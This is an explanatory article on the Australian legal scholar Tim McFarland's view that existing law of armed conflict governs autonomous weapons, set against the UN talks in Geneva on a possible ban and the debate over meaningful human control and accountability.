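# Tim McFarland on banning autonomous weapons and the UN talks in Geneva

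## The dispute over autonomous weapons and McFarland's place in it

Tim McFarland is an Australian legal scholar, also trained in engineering, who studies how the law of armed conflict applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. He argues that existing law already governs such weapons and does not prohibit them as a class. He describes his 2020 book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, as "deliberately neutral" on whether states should build them.

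Governments and campaigners have argued over autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly at the United Nations in Geneva. One side wants a new treaty prohibiting some or all of them. The other, which includes the United States and Russia, says existing law is enough. McFarland's legal conclusions overlap with the second side's, so it matters exactly what he claims and who has paid for his research.

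### What counts as an autonomous weapon

There is no universally accepted definition of an autonomous weapon system (AWS), or of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) referred to in UN documents. The closest is from November 2024, when states at the Geneva talks provisionally agreed to define such a weapon as a system that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human user". The Pentagon's definition is similar. According to *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US legislators, both definitions are based on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is.

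The Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, is a good example. It is a last defence against anti-ship missiles, which can leave a crew only seconds to react. Its radar searches for incoming objects, and a computer works out from their speed and course whether any of them threatens the ship. In automatic mode, the gun then aims and fires without anyone approving the individual shot. The crew decide earlier, when they switch that mode on, and they can switch it off again. None of this needs artificial intelligence in the modern sense. The gun is also a fairly easy case legally, since it fires at fast objects near its own ship, usually far from civilians.

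Loitering munitions are a harder case. These drones circle over an area until their sensors detect a target, then dive into it. The manufacturer of the Harpy, an Israeli model, describes it as fully autonomous, and Israel has reportedly exported it to five countries. *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a primer from the Australian disarmament group SafeGround, cites many reports that both sides in the Ukraine war use loitering munitions with autonomous functions. But as of February 2025, US defence officials had not verified claims that fully autonomous weapons had been used there.

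The choice of definition affects which weapons a ban would cover. A Phalanx in automatic mode appears to be an autonomous weapon under the 2024 wording, but the Geneva talks leave existing systems aside, which is why diplomats speak of any ban as "pre-emptive". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of groups seeking a treaty, uses a different test. In *Defining Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), it states that it aims to ban weapons that would select targets and use force "without meaningful human control", a phrase with no settled meaning. A gun with an attentive crew might meet the 2024 definition but not the Campaign's. McFarland stays close to the 2024 definition. He studies autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, as a capability that almost any type of weapon might have, and considers functions such as navigation only where they contribute to that.

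### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight, regardless of who started the war or why. Most of the rules relevant to autonomous weapons are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, though none of them mentions such weapons. The treaty had 174 member states when McFarland wrote his book. The United States has never ratified it, but many of its provisions restate customary law, which binds every state.

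The rule of distinction permits attacks only on military targets, not on civilians or civilian objects. A related rule prohibits inherently indiscriminate weapons, which cannot be aimed at a specific military target or have effects that cannot be limited as the law requires. Supporters of an outright ban often argue from these rules that a machine has no lawful use if it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. Whether that follows depends on where a commander uses the machine and against what, as the example of the Phalanx suggests.

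Proportionality applies even when the target is legitimate. An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A commander who finds an enemy gun beside an apartment block has no formula or common unit of measurement for weighing one against the other. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry* argues that AI arguably can never comply, because it cannot understand the intrinsic value of human life. That objection assumes that the machine does the weighing, but McFarland does not accept that this is the machine's task under the law.

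His reason comes partly from the third set of rules, on precautions in attack. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. McFarland stresses in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* that these duties belong to people. The duty to call off an attack is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody can recall. A UN war crimes tribunal indicated in 2000 that Article 57 had become customary law, though some scholars think parts of it go further than customary law.

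Before any of this, Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own weapons reviews and need not publish them, so outsiders can rarely check the result. Weapons that keep learning after their review add another problem. In an episode of Law and the Future of War, a University of Queensland podcast, the military lawyer Damian Copeland discusses whether a single review could suffice for such a weapon. McFarland and Zena Assaad wrote a 2023 article on the same problem.

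### How the Geneva talks work

The forum for the dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty for banning or restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It consists of a short framework convention and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. States could add a sixth on autonomous weapons, but only by consensus. The Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains that a single nation can block a decision in the CCW, whereas the UN General Assembly decides by majority. It suggests that the consensus rule clearly mattered to governments when they chose the venue.

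The first meeting took place in Geneva on 13–16 May 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014) calls it the first multilateral meeting on the topic. Two more informal rounds followed, and in 2016 the member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Every CCW member belongs to the group, according to *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), and other states, international organisations, campaigners and academics may attend.

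The group has agreed on some guiding principles, which the CCW's members endorsed in 2019. They include that IHL applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Further agreement has proved difficult. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running history of the talks, records that in 2021 the group could not agree even on how to reflect its discussions. UNA-UK, a British charity that favours regulation, blamed a few states, including Britain, the United States, India and Russia, which it said had used the consensus rule to block progress after most states had called for treaty negotiations.

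Two years later Russia insisted that observers and campaigners leave the room for the final hours. In *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, Moyes (2023) reports with some exasperation that the talks concluded that states must not use weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Existing law already prohibited this. Richard Moyes works for Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the provision on weapons reviews.

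From 2024 the group worked under a mandate to formulate elements of "an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording kept both camps in the talks because it allowed for either a treaty or a non-binding document. The last sessions under the mandate were held in March and August–September 2026, before a CCW Review Conference that November. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, that the conference had the power to open negotiations on a binding protocol.

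### Who wants what

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots dates from 2012 and had more than 240 member organisations in 70 countries by April 2025, according to SafeGround. It seeks a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body with a special role in promoting IHL, was involved from the start. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* records that the organization brought together 13 individual specialists and government experts from 21 states in March 2014, and gave the first CCW meeting a summary of their discussions two months later. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended new binding rules.

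Austria has been prominent among the states that want a treaty. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), written when Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign, describes a proposal by Austria and others that the CCW agree that November on a mandate to negotiate. France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States rejected new law. In early 2025, the Congressional Research Service counted 29 supporters of a pre-emptive ban, most of them without large arms industries, and 11 opponents.

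Those opponents do not agree on an alternative. The United States holds that existing IHL is sufficient and that autonomous weapons might spare civilians by striking more accurately. Russia also claims gains in accuracy, and adds that there is no proper precedent for banning a whole class of weapons in advance. Germany and Spain are also listed as opponents, yet in late 2023 both supported a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. China fits neither group. It would ban "unacceptable" systems, but its definition covers only lethal weapons that no one can stop once launched, that kill indiscriminately and that learn by themselves, and such weapons would already be illegal.

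Australia, McFarland's country, is among the 11 opponents. It has focused on weapons reviews and hosted two expert meetings on how to conduct them.

### McFarland's career, funding and part in the debate

McFarland took a degree in mechanical engineering and worked in information technology before he turned to law. He also has a degree in economics and has worked in the IHL department of the Australian Red Cross. He completed his doctorate at Melbourne Law School in 2017 with a thesis on the status of autonomous weapons under IHL. As a research fellow at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, he then joined a group studying values in defence technology at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Cambridge University Press published a revised version of the thesis as his 2020 book, and he moved to the University of Queensland's law school, which hosts the Law and the Future of War research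 group.

Tim McFarland's staff profile at the University of Queensland still lists him as a Research Fellow. The page is undated and its newest publications are from 2023, so it does not show whether he still held the post at the end of 2026. There is no sign of a later appointment elsewhere.

Defence money has supported much of this work. His Queensland policy brief on human intervention, by which he means an operator's direct part in running a weapon, received money from the Australian government's Next Generation Technologies Fund through Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre. McFarland says the views are his own and not necessarily the government's. His book *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* acknowledges support from the Australian Research Council and the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, with a similar disclaimer about the Air Force.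 The Australian and US governments both oppose a pre-emptive ban, so readers should know about the funding, but it is weak evidence of bias. The doctorate behind the book predates his Queensland research, and he sets out his legal reasoning in enough detail for critics to test it.

There is no known record that McFarland has addressed the GGE, joined a national delegation or contributed to a submission. He does not appear on the United Nations' *List of participants* (2019), although several of his associates do. His group in Canberra sent two colleagues, including his frequent co-author Jai Galliott. Rain Liivoja of Queensland attended both for his university and as an adviser to Estonia's defence ministry, and the head of Trusted Autonomous Systems also attended. McFarland was not on the expert panel that opened the August 2018 session, whose speakers appear in Reaching Critical Will's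 *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The University of Queensland's *Research Papers* include a 2023 report on what states had told the GGE about weapons reviews, which his Queensland colleagues wrote without him.

McFarland engages with the UN process through his publications and some public explanation. He has written for the ICRC's law blog. He also explained the concept of autonomy in a podcast interview, *What does autonomy mean in the context of lethal autonomous weapons*. His interviewers, Gaeta and Jain, had both attended the 2019 talks for a Geneva institute.

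McFarland is neutral only on whether states should develop these weapons. He writes that this decision has to rest on considerations much wider than IHL, and he names ethics, strategy and politics among the subjects the debate has drawn in. He does take a position on the legal question. In the book, he argues for a particular understanding of how existing law applies to the new technology, and in a 2021 chapter he and Galliott set out to problematise what its title calls "the meaningful human control argument against killer robots".

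McFarland's book also covers only wars between states and assumes that the gun or missile itself is lawful apart from its autonomy. It sets aside the many statements in the international debate about what the law should become, so a finding that present law allows a weapon does not settle whether states should change that law.

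## Why he holds that existing law already applies

McFarland begins by asking what kind of thing an autonomous weapon is. In *Is an Autonomous Weapon System Just a Machine?* (2020), an essay for his publisher's blog, he describes two answers and says regulators will struggle to achieve anything useful until they settle the disagreement. One answer is that an autonomous weapon is a computer-controlled weapon with a very capable control system that people designed. Guns like the Phalanx have worked this way for decades. The other is that the machine takes over the role of the soldier who would otherwise have aimed and fired. It then seems natural to judge the machine as one would judge the soldier, and to ask whether it can obey the rules of distinction and proportionality.

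Treating an autonomous weapon as a machine raises different legal questions from treating it as a substitute soldier. If it is a machine, lawyers ask, as they would about any new weapon, whether the state that owns it and the people who use it can still meet their obligations. If it is a substitute soldier, they must first work out whether the soldier's obligations somehow pass to the machine. McFarland presents both views fairly evenly in the essay, but his own legal reasoning treats the weapon as a machine.

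### The argument in four steps

Put briefly, the argument is this:

- An autonomous weapon is a machine that runs software people wrote.
- Only people and states have duties under IHL.
- The legal question is therefore whether people and states can meet those duties when they use the machine.
- No general rule of IHL forbids autonomy as such.

The claim about software is easy to accept for a Phalanx, but harder to accept for systems that learn from examples. Engineers choose the examples and the goal, but nobody writes the rules that the finished system follows, and sometimes nobody can explain them. The machine is still not a soldier, but it is harder to predict. That is a problem later in the argument, which relies on people knowing what their weapons will do.

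Few people dispute that the duties belong to humans, and campaigners for a treaty agree. Liivoja, Massingham, McFarland and a fourth colleague write that anyone who uses an autonomous weapon must therefore be reasonably confident about how it will behave. IHL doesn't require certainty and has never set an exact level of confidence. A commander who fires a well-tested artillery shell at a verified target, far from any civilians, is not responsible if the shell misfires and kills some. But nobody may lawfully use a weapon so unpredictable that no user could be confident enough.

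The group gives the example of a ground weapon that finds and attacks armed vehicles but cannot clearly identify people. The state has tested and approved it. In a patrolled zone with no civilians, using it raises no legal problem. In farmland where farmers carry guns against predators, the commander may need to restrict its settings. In a crowded city with high crime and frequent unrest, using it would be legally problematic. The weapon is the same in all three places, so the example supports McFarland's view that the legality of an attack depends on what people do with the weapon.

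IHL also prohibits some weapons however they are used, including those that by their nature are indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Whether a weapon is prohibited on these grounds depends on its normal intended use. An autonomous weapon could be, but Liivoja and his co-authors see no reason why every one must be.

The four authors' argument about the Martens Clause is less secure. Under this clause, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. The four think it has had limited relevance to weapons since 1977, when Additional Protocol I put the general rules on weapons into treaty form. They acknowledge considerable disagreement about the clause, and campaigners rely on it heavily.

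McFarland concludes in his book that IHL "presents no impenetrable barriers" to the continued development and use of autonomous weapons. Courtney Westphal, who reviewed the book, calls this its primary conclusion. It is a modest conclusion, since IHL could still prohibit many autonomous weapons, and it does not establish that any particular weapon is lawful.

### What autonomy does change

McFarland thinks autonomy does change some things. In *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems*, an article for a 2015 issue of the International Review of the Red Cross that went online in March 2016, he argues that the systems that present legal challenges are those that "make decisions" which the law regulates. He excludes remotely piloted drones because a human operator still controls their critical functions.

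McFarland argues that autonomy moves decisions to developers and deployers, who make them earlier, in more general terms and with less information. A soldier guarding a gate, for example, sees a particular truck and driver approaching and decides whether to shoot. If an autonomous gun guards the gate, people have already made much of that decision. Developers chose which shapes, speeds and movements count as a threat, perhaps years ago and for every truck at every gate. An officer chose to switch the gun on at this gate tonight. Neither the developers nor the officer know as much about the truck as the soldier would.

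He concedes briefly in the article that there may be limits to how well IHL can regulate this new relationship between soldiers and weapons. The concession is important because the duties to take precautions fall on people who plan or decide on an attack. A programmer who sets a recognition threshold two years earlier does neither, at least in the ordinary sense. The law still binds the officer at the gate, but the programmer now makes part of the decision, and the law's rules on attacks hardly mention people in that role.

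This does not lead him to support a ban, partly because he doubts that autonomy resembles the things states have banned before. He contrasts it with blinding lasers, which states prohibited in a 1995 CCW protocol. Those lasers have one definable effect, permanent blindness, so a treaty can forbid weapons that are meant to cause it. Autonomy is a way of controlling a weapon, whether a missile, a gun or a mine, and it has no characteristic injury. This makes a ban hard to draft, though probably not impossible. A treaty could define the prohibited weapons by what they attack, such as people, or by how much control the user has.

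In the same article, the test for legal objections to autonomous weapons is whether any would remain if the system performed as well as a human.

Suppose that soldiers at the gate wrongly fire on civilians in 2 of every 1,000 encounters, and that the autonomous gun does so in 10. These figures are illustrative, and IHL sets no permitted error rate. A critic can fairly object that the gun kills more civilians, but that is an objection to how well the gun works, and it would also apply to a rifle with a bad sight. Now suppose that better sensors bring the gun's errors down to 2. If this satisfies the critic, the problem was never autonomy. A critic who still objects has to identify something the law requires of a human that good performance cannot replace, perhaps accountability or human control over each attack.

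Asking whether a weapon performs "as well as a human" is useful for sorting objections, but it doesn't decide whether an attack is lawful. A gun that performs much worse than a soldier could be lawful in an empty desert, while one that performs equally well could be unlawful in a market if the commander had a safer option. A gun and a soldier with the same average performance can also pose different risks. Soldiers mostly make separate mistakes, but a thousand guns running the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day. McFarland covers shared vulnerabilities and runaway failures in the book, and the comparison with a human would have to include them.

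Others compare machines and soldiers directly. Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* describes a debate between "techno-pessimists", who insist that autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with IHL, and "techno-optimists", who believe that they eventually will and could make war less violent. McFarland's argument doesn't depend on either prediction. If the pessimists are right about a given weapon, existing law bars commanders from using it where its failings would lead to violations.

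### Can a machine judge a target?

Human Rights Watch set out the case against relying on existing law in a 2021 briefing paper with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Part of the case concerns distinction. Fighters often wear no uniform and try to blend in with civilians, and a soldier in uniform may be wounded or surrendering and so no longer a lawful target. To tell who is a lawful target, an attacker may have to interpret a tone of voice, a facial expression or a local custom. In *Australia Out of the Loop*, a report for SafeGround, Caldwell (2020) gives the example of a child who picks up a gun from the ground in a war zone. A machine that treats anyone with a gun as a combatant would attack the child, whereas a person might hold back.

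Under McFarland's approach, these examples show where commanders may not use such a machine. If a commander expects children or farmers with guns, and the weapon cannot tell them from fighters, the commander breaks the law by sending it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, also argues that critics misunderstand the rule and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

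This is a good answer to the claim that every autonomous weapon violates the rule of distinction. McFarland also accepts most of what critics say about the battles that worry them. The two sides might reach the same verdict today on a weapon that searches for and attacks people in a city. Campaigners want states to put that verdict in writing in advance, while McFarland's reading of the law leaves each state and commander to decide case by case.

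Proportionality is harder for McFarland to deal with. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine that identifies targets poorly will also estimate civilian harm poorly, and that weighing this harm against military advantage takes moral judgement and common sense. It also argues that small changes in the facts can change the right answer, and that no programmer can foresee them all. McFarland again answers that the weighing is the commander's job, and that the commander does it before launch. That seems right for a missile that flies for two minutes towards a remote radar station, but if a drone searches a district all afternoon, the commander's judgement may be out of date by the time the drone attacks. Existing law can require a shorter search or a smaller area, but it sets no figure for either, so much depends on the commander's good faith.

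### Who answers for unlawful deaths?

The other main objection is that an autonomous weapon could kill civilians unlawfully and leave nobody to blame. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) describes obstacles to holding individuals accountable under criminal and civil law. The 2021 paper repeats the concern that it would be difficult to convict a commander or operator who could neither predict nor control what the weapon did.

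Crootof (2016) states the objection precisely in *War Torts*. An autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. This would look like a war crime, but nobody would be criminally liable under existing international law.

In *Accountability* (2020), a chapter of his book, McFarland denies that autonomy would create a general gap in accountability and so make the law ineffective. He sees an autonomous weapon as a machine that a person chose to use and a state supplied, and he argues that the law already covers both the person and the state. He then tests this argument on the war crime of attacking civilians, which the International Criminal Court can try.

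Whether the commander is guilty depends on what he or she intended and knew. A commander who sends the weapon to kill civilians is guilty, as with any other weapon. The same is probably true of one who knows that it will hit civilians in the ordinary course of events. If a well-tested weapon fails in a way that nobody could foresee, the commander has committed no crime, but neither has a soldier who kills civilians by an honest mistake. The difficult case is a commander who sees a serious risk that the weapon will attack civilians and accepts it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, normally requires both intent and knowledge. Recklessness is not enough, and in the Katanga case the court declined to relax the requirement.

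Autonomy probably widens this gap, because a weapon whose behaviour is hard to predict makes it easier to take a serious risk without knowing the result, though reckless commanders existed before autonomous weapons. McFarland seems to recognise the problem, since his book recommends ways to adapt the Rome Statute to autonomous weapons.

Developers are the other weak point. If autonomy moves decisions to them, responsibility ought to follow. In 2014, McFarland and the international lawyer Tim McCormack examined whether developers could be liable for war crimes. Rethinking SLIC, a site on liability for international crimes, quotes their observation that a highly autonomous weapon could "partly or fully displace combat personnel" from their traditional roles. McFarland and McCormack found that developers' new role creates the potential for liability, but conceded that existing statutes and case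 law may pose significant obstacles.

Developers are hard to hold responsible for war crimes, partly because a war crime has to be connected with an armed conflict and developers often finish their work in peacetime. They also rarely intend or know of any particular attack. Under the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime is normally liable only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it, which would exclude an engineer who was merely careless. McFarland's book discusses the Zyklon B case, in which a British military court in 1946 convicted two men whose firm had supplied poison gas to concentration camps. The men knew what the gas was for, whereas an engineer who overlooks a software fault doesn't know about the harm it will cause.

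McFarland and McCormack concede a fairly specific gap, which is that the people who gain influence over attacks are the hardest to hold responsible under international criminal law.

States remain responsible under international law for what their forces do, and autonomy hardly changes that. But McFarland finds that state responsibility is unlikely to restrain violations sufficiently on its own. He surveys alternatives in civil and administrative law, and values weapons reviews as a way to hold states to account before anyone is hurt, though complex software makes the reviews technically difficult. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would ever be accountable, but a weaker one for the relatives of people killed by a weapon that everyone handled carelessly and nobody meant to misuse. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) still lists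 accountability among the pressing questions about these weapons.

### Reasons for new law that his argument leaves standing

Much of Human Rights Watch's 2021 case would still hold even if McFarland were right on every point so far. At the GGE that autumn, at least 20 states and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, argued for new law, while India, Russia and the United States called existing law sufficient. Human Rights Watch argues that this disagreement itself shows the need for clearer rules, because if states cannot agree on what IHL permits, some will build weapons that others consider illegal. McFarland's argument is careful, but it is one interpretation, and states are not obliged to adopt it.

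The organisation also points out that IHL focuses on the use of weapons, whereas an arms race can begin with their development and production. IHL applies only in armed conflict, and police or border guards might use the same systems in peacetime. The drafters of the Geneva Conventions and their protocols also presumably assumed that only humans would apply force. McFarland could accept all of this, given the limits he sets on his book.

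Human Rights Watch also draws a different lesson from blinding lasers. States disagreed over whether existing law allowed those weapons, but still banned them in advance because a dedicated treaty would make the law clear. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks existing rules make new ones pointless. It doesn't solve the drafting problem McFarland raises, because blinding lasers were much easier to define than autonomous weapons.

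### A narrower claim than the case against a ban

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then both at the US Naval War College, use similar legal reasoning to reach a stronger conclusion. They wrote *Out of the Loop* (2013) in reply to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban. Like McFarland, they accept that some conceivable autonomous weapons would be illegal in themselves and others only if someone misused them. But they call an outright ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense".

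McFarland's argument cannot support the last two of those grounds. Schmitt and Thurnher say that giving up such weapons before anyone fully understands them would be irresponsible from a national security standpoint, and that a ban might remove a way to reduce civilian deaths. They also called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage, a reason that is much weaker now that major powers have developed these systems. By contrast, even a supporter of a treaty could accept McFarland's whole account of present law.

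No ban advocate appears to have criticised McFarland by name. They criticise the position that existing law is enough, and the institutions that study how to apply it. Caldwell comes closest, describing an AU$9 million project to build ethics and law into the programming of autonomous weapons as "most worrying". The project's partners included both universities that have employed McFarland as a research fellow. Caldwell objects that such research helps Australia keep its options open, and that a successful project would still leave many of the ethical concerns unaddressed.

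In *Tim Mcfarland, Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, a review for a think tank in Islamabad, Khan praises the legal analysis in McFarland's book but faults it for focusing narrowly on IHL and leaving out the views of strategists, policymakers and campaigners. Khan also reports that McFarland recommends a moratorium until suitable law exists. The publisher's summary of the book's last chapter, *Recommendations* (2020), describes advice on how to define autonomous weapons and an outline for regulating them that follows the approach of existing CCW protocols, but it does not mention a moratorium.

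## How much human control he thinks the law requires

If IHL places its duties on people, those people need some control over the weapons they use. Hardly anyone in the debate denies this, even among the governments that oppose a treaty. The disagreement is about what kind of control is needed, especially whether a person must be able to step in while the weapon is working.

### The demand he answers

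The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, traces it to Richard Moyes, who urged the British government in 2013 to regulate autonomous weapons and to focus on control "over individual attacks". Human Rights Watch took the same position and added that control over an operation as a whole is not enough. The GGE now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political.

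Moyes explained the idea further with Heather Roff, then a researcher at Oxford, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for delegates in Geneva. They start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer signals, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. Roff and Moyes then set out what control needs:

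- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings
- action by a person while that information still holds, with a chance to intervene in time
- people who will answer for the result.

This allows machines to do more than the slogan suggests. When events move too fast for people to intervene, Roff and Moyes allow another system to do so. They also do not settle how much human control engineers can program into a weapon.

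The ICRC wants human control for both legal and ethical reasons. The legal problem, according to its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), is that someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will attack, or when or where, which makes the rules on attacks harder to apply. The ethical concern is that people should remain responsible for decisions to kill. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) calls for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack.

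### Software as human control

McFarland took up the question three months later in "Autonomous weapons and human control", a post on the ICRC's law blog on 18 July 2018. The post came out of a meeting in Melbourne on new military technology in cities. The ICRC does not treat the blog's posts as its own policy.

McFarland argues that by writing a weapon's software, people also define the process that leads to an attack, even if a soldier would have reasoned differently. He concludes that autonomous control is itself "an exercise of human control", even if no one can watch or intervene. The commander still decides, though the decision may be more like setting a policy than choosing a target.

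He therefore argues that meaningful human control means using whatever measures, human or technical, will keep an operation within the commander's intent and every legal and ethical limit, rather than having someone interact with the weapon for its own sake. Some operations, but not all, will need a person to approve each attack or supervise the weapon.

Under McFarland's definition, forces could rely on autonomy only as far as they can show that the weapon will stay within those limits. If they can't show it, they would have to restrict the weapon or involve a person more closely.

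This second part of the argument is much stronger than the first. A weapon's behaviour comes from software that people wrote, but it doesn't follow that anyone can direct that behaviour when it matters. McFarland himself says that software determines what the weapon does "barring malfunctions", and malfunctions are a large part of what worries his opponents. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2020) accepts that autonomy will never remove people from decisions completely. It worries that autonomy puts more distance, in time, space and understanding, between a decision to use force and the consequences.

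Wood reaches a conclusion close to McFarland's through a different argument. He argues that commanders can control a weapon they cannot recall by limiting where it goes, how long it operates and what it may attack, just as someone who sets a thermostat controls a room's temperature without standing over the heating. He calls some versions of meaningful human control a "ban in disguise". A strict demand for direct control over each attack would rule out missile defences like the Phalanx. But Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after launch.

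### Objections from readers

The sharpest comment under McFarland's post was also about learning. A reader accepted that programmers might control a weapon until it learned something, but didn't see how they could control it afterwards, since they couldn't anticipate what it would learn.

McFarland answered that developers would have to restrict in advance what the weapon could learn, and then test the learning software like any other program. He admitted that this left questions open. Must developers foresee every change in behaviour, or only make sure that the weapon stays within acceptable limits? Does each significant new behaviour need its own legal review, or should lawyers review the learning process itself? He agreed that the answers could change the debate.

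His later, partial answer is that repeated reviews in the field can be lawful if each one also covers what the weapon might reasonably learn before the next. That may be feasible for a weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle, but it is much harder for one that learns what counts as a target.

Another reader asked what was "meaningful" about control that works only in a limited range of situations and only if everything goes to plan. McFarland replied that one has to judge the combined effect of all the controls on a weapon, including live commands from an operator and instructions in its software. He thought better learning technology would not fundamentally change this, because armed forces could still use it only in ways that kept them within legal and ethical limits.

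Controls may not be interchangeable, which is a problem for adding them up in this way. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), say human control has three purposes. It should stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, make it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. Good software can help with the first, but it cannot stand trial or be a moral agent, so on this view better engineering cannot make up for the absence of a person.

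In another comment, a reader doubted that a programmer's decision about how to build the software could simply stand in for the weapon's later classification of a particular object as a military target. None of McFarland's replies addresses this directly, although it is probably the weakest point in the claim that software is human control.

### Enough intervention to meet one's duties

In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022), McFarland separates the direct handling of a weapon, such as assessing a target, aiming and pulling the trigger, from the many other things states do to keep force within the law, including training, rules of engagement and the vetting of targets. Autonomy removes the direct handling, which he calls "human intervention".

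IHL does not specify any type or amount of human intervention. McFarland infers from the duties it places on people that they must be able to intervene at least enough to meet their normal obligations in a given operation. For this they need enough information about the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and enough ability to change what the weapon does when circumstances change. Roff and Moyes ask for much the same, but they want timely intervention to be possible in every case, whereas McFarland's minimum depends on the operation.

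McFarland acknowledges that some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard of human control, but he points out that in practice armed forces fire missiles that nobody can guide in flight and leave mines in place for long periods without direct supervision. Mines are an awkward precedent for him, because states agreed a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 even though the general rules had permitted them.

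Some lawyers ask for less human control than McFarland does, and others ask for more. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) argues that the rules on precautions do not require human judgement in selecting and attacking targets. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), Elliot Winter of Newcastle University describes McFarland's view as permissive and outside the prevailing opinion of scholars and diplomats. Winter thinks the safest course is always to keep these weapons under an operator's direct control, partly because AI systems can reproduce racial and gender biases.

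Winter is right that McFarland doesn't require constant supervision, but makes him sound more in favour of autonomy than he is. Winter quotes him, with an ellipsis mid-sentence, as writing that autonomous weapons may greatly reduce the need for direct human intervention. In his summary of the 2022 paper, McFarland says in a very similar sentence that they may reduce "the need for, or the possibility of" intervention. He is describing a complication for the law there, and making intervention impossible would hardly be an advantage.

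### Ten minutes at sea, ten hours over a town

McFarland suggests treating the legal requirement as a form of risk management. The person responsible for a manual weapon has to operate it properly. With an autonomous weapon, the control system does part of the operating, and the person's task is to watch for and respond to developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation. He identifies three risks: complex software may behave in unexpected ways, automated systems tend to fail in conditions their developers did not prepare them for, and a failure can escalate if nobody can stop it.

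A hypothetical drone carries four small missiles and attacks anything transmitting a certain military radar signal. A commander sends it over open sea for ten minutes to find an enemy missile boat. Patrol aircraft have confirmed that no civilian ships are within 15 kilometres of the search area. A ship travelling at 30 knots covers only about 9 kilometres in ten minutes, so none can arrive before the drone switches itself off. An operator would have little to do, and under McFarland's approach the law might not require anyone to be able to intervene after launch.

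Now suppose the commander sends the same drone over a town for ten hours to find a radar mounted on a lorry. The lorry is a lawful target. At eight in the morning it stands in an empty yard, but at noon it is next to a queue for bread. The radar signal hasn't changed, and the drone has no sensor that would detect the queue. Someone therefore needs an up-to-date view of the street and a working way to call off the attack. If the enemy can jam the link, the commander should not send the drone unless it will stop attacking when it loses contact.

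All three of McFarland's risks are greater over the town. The software has more time to receive a rare combination of inputs that causes an error. Signals may bounce off buildings in ways the developers never tested. If the drone starts to mistake a civilian transmitter for a military radar, it could fire all four missiles into inhabited streets before anyone stops it.

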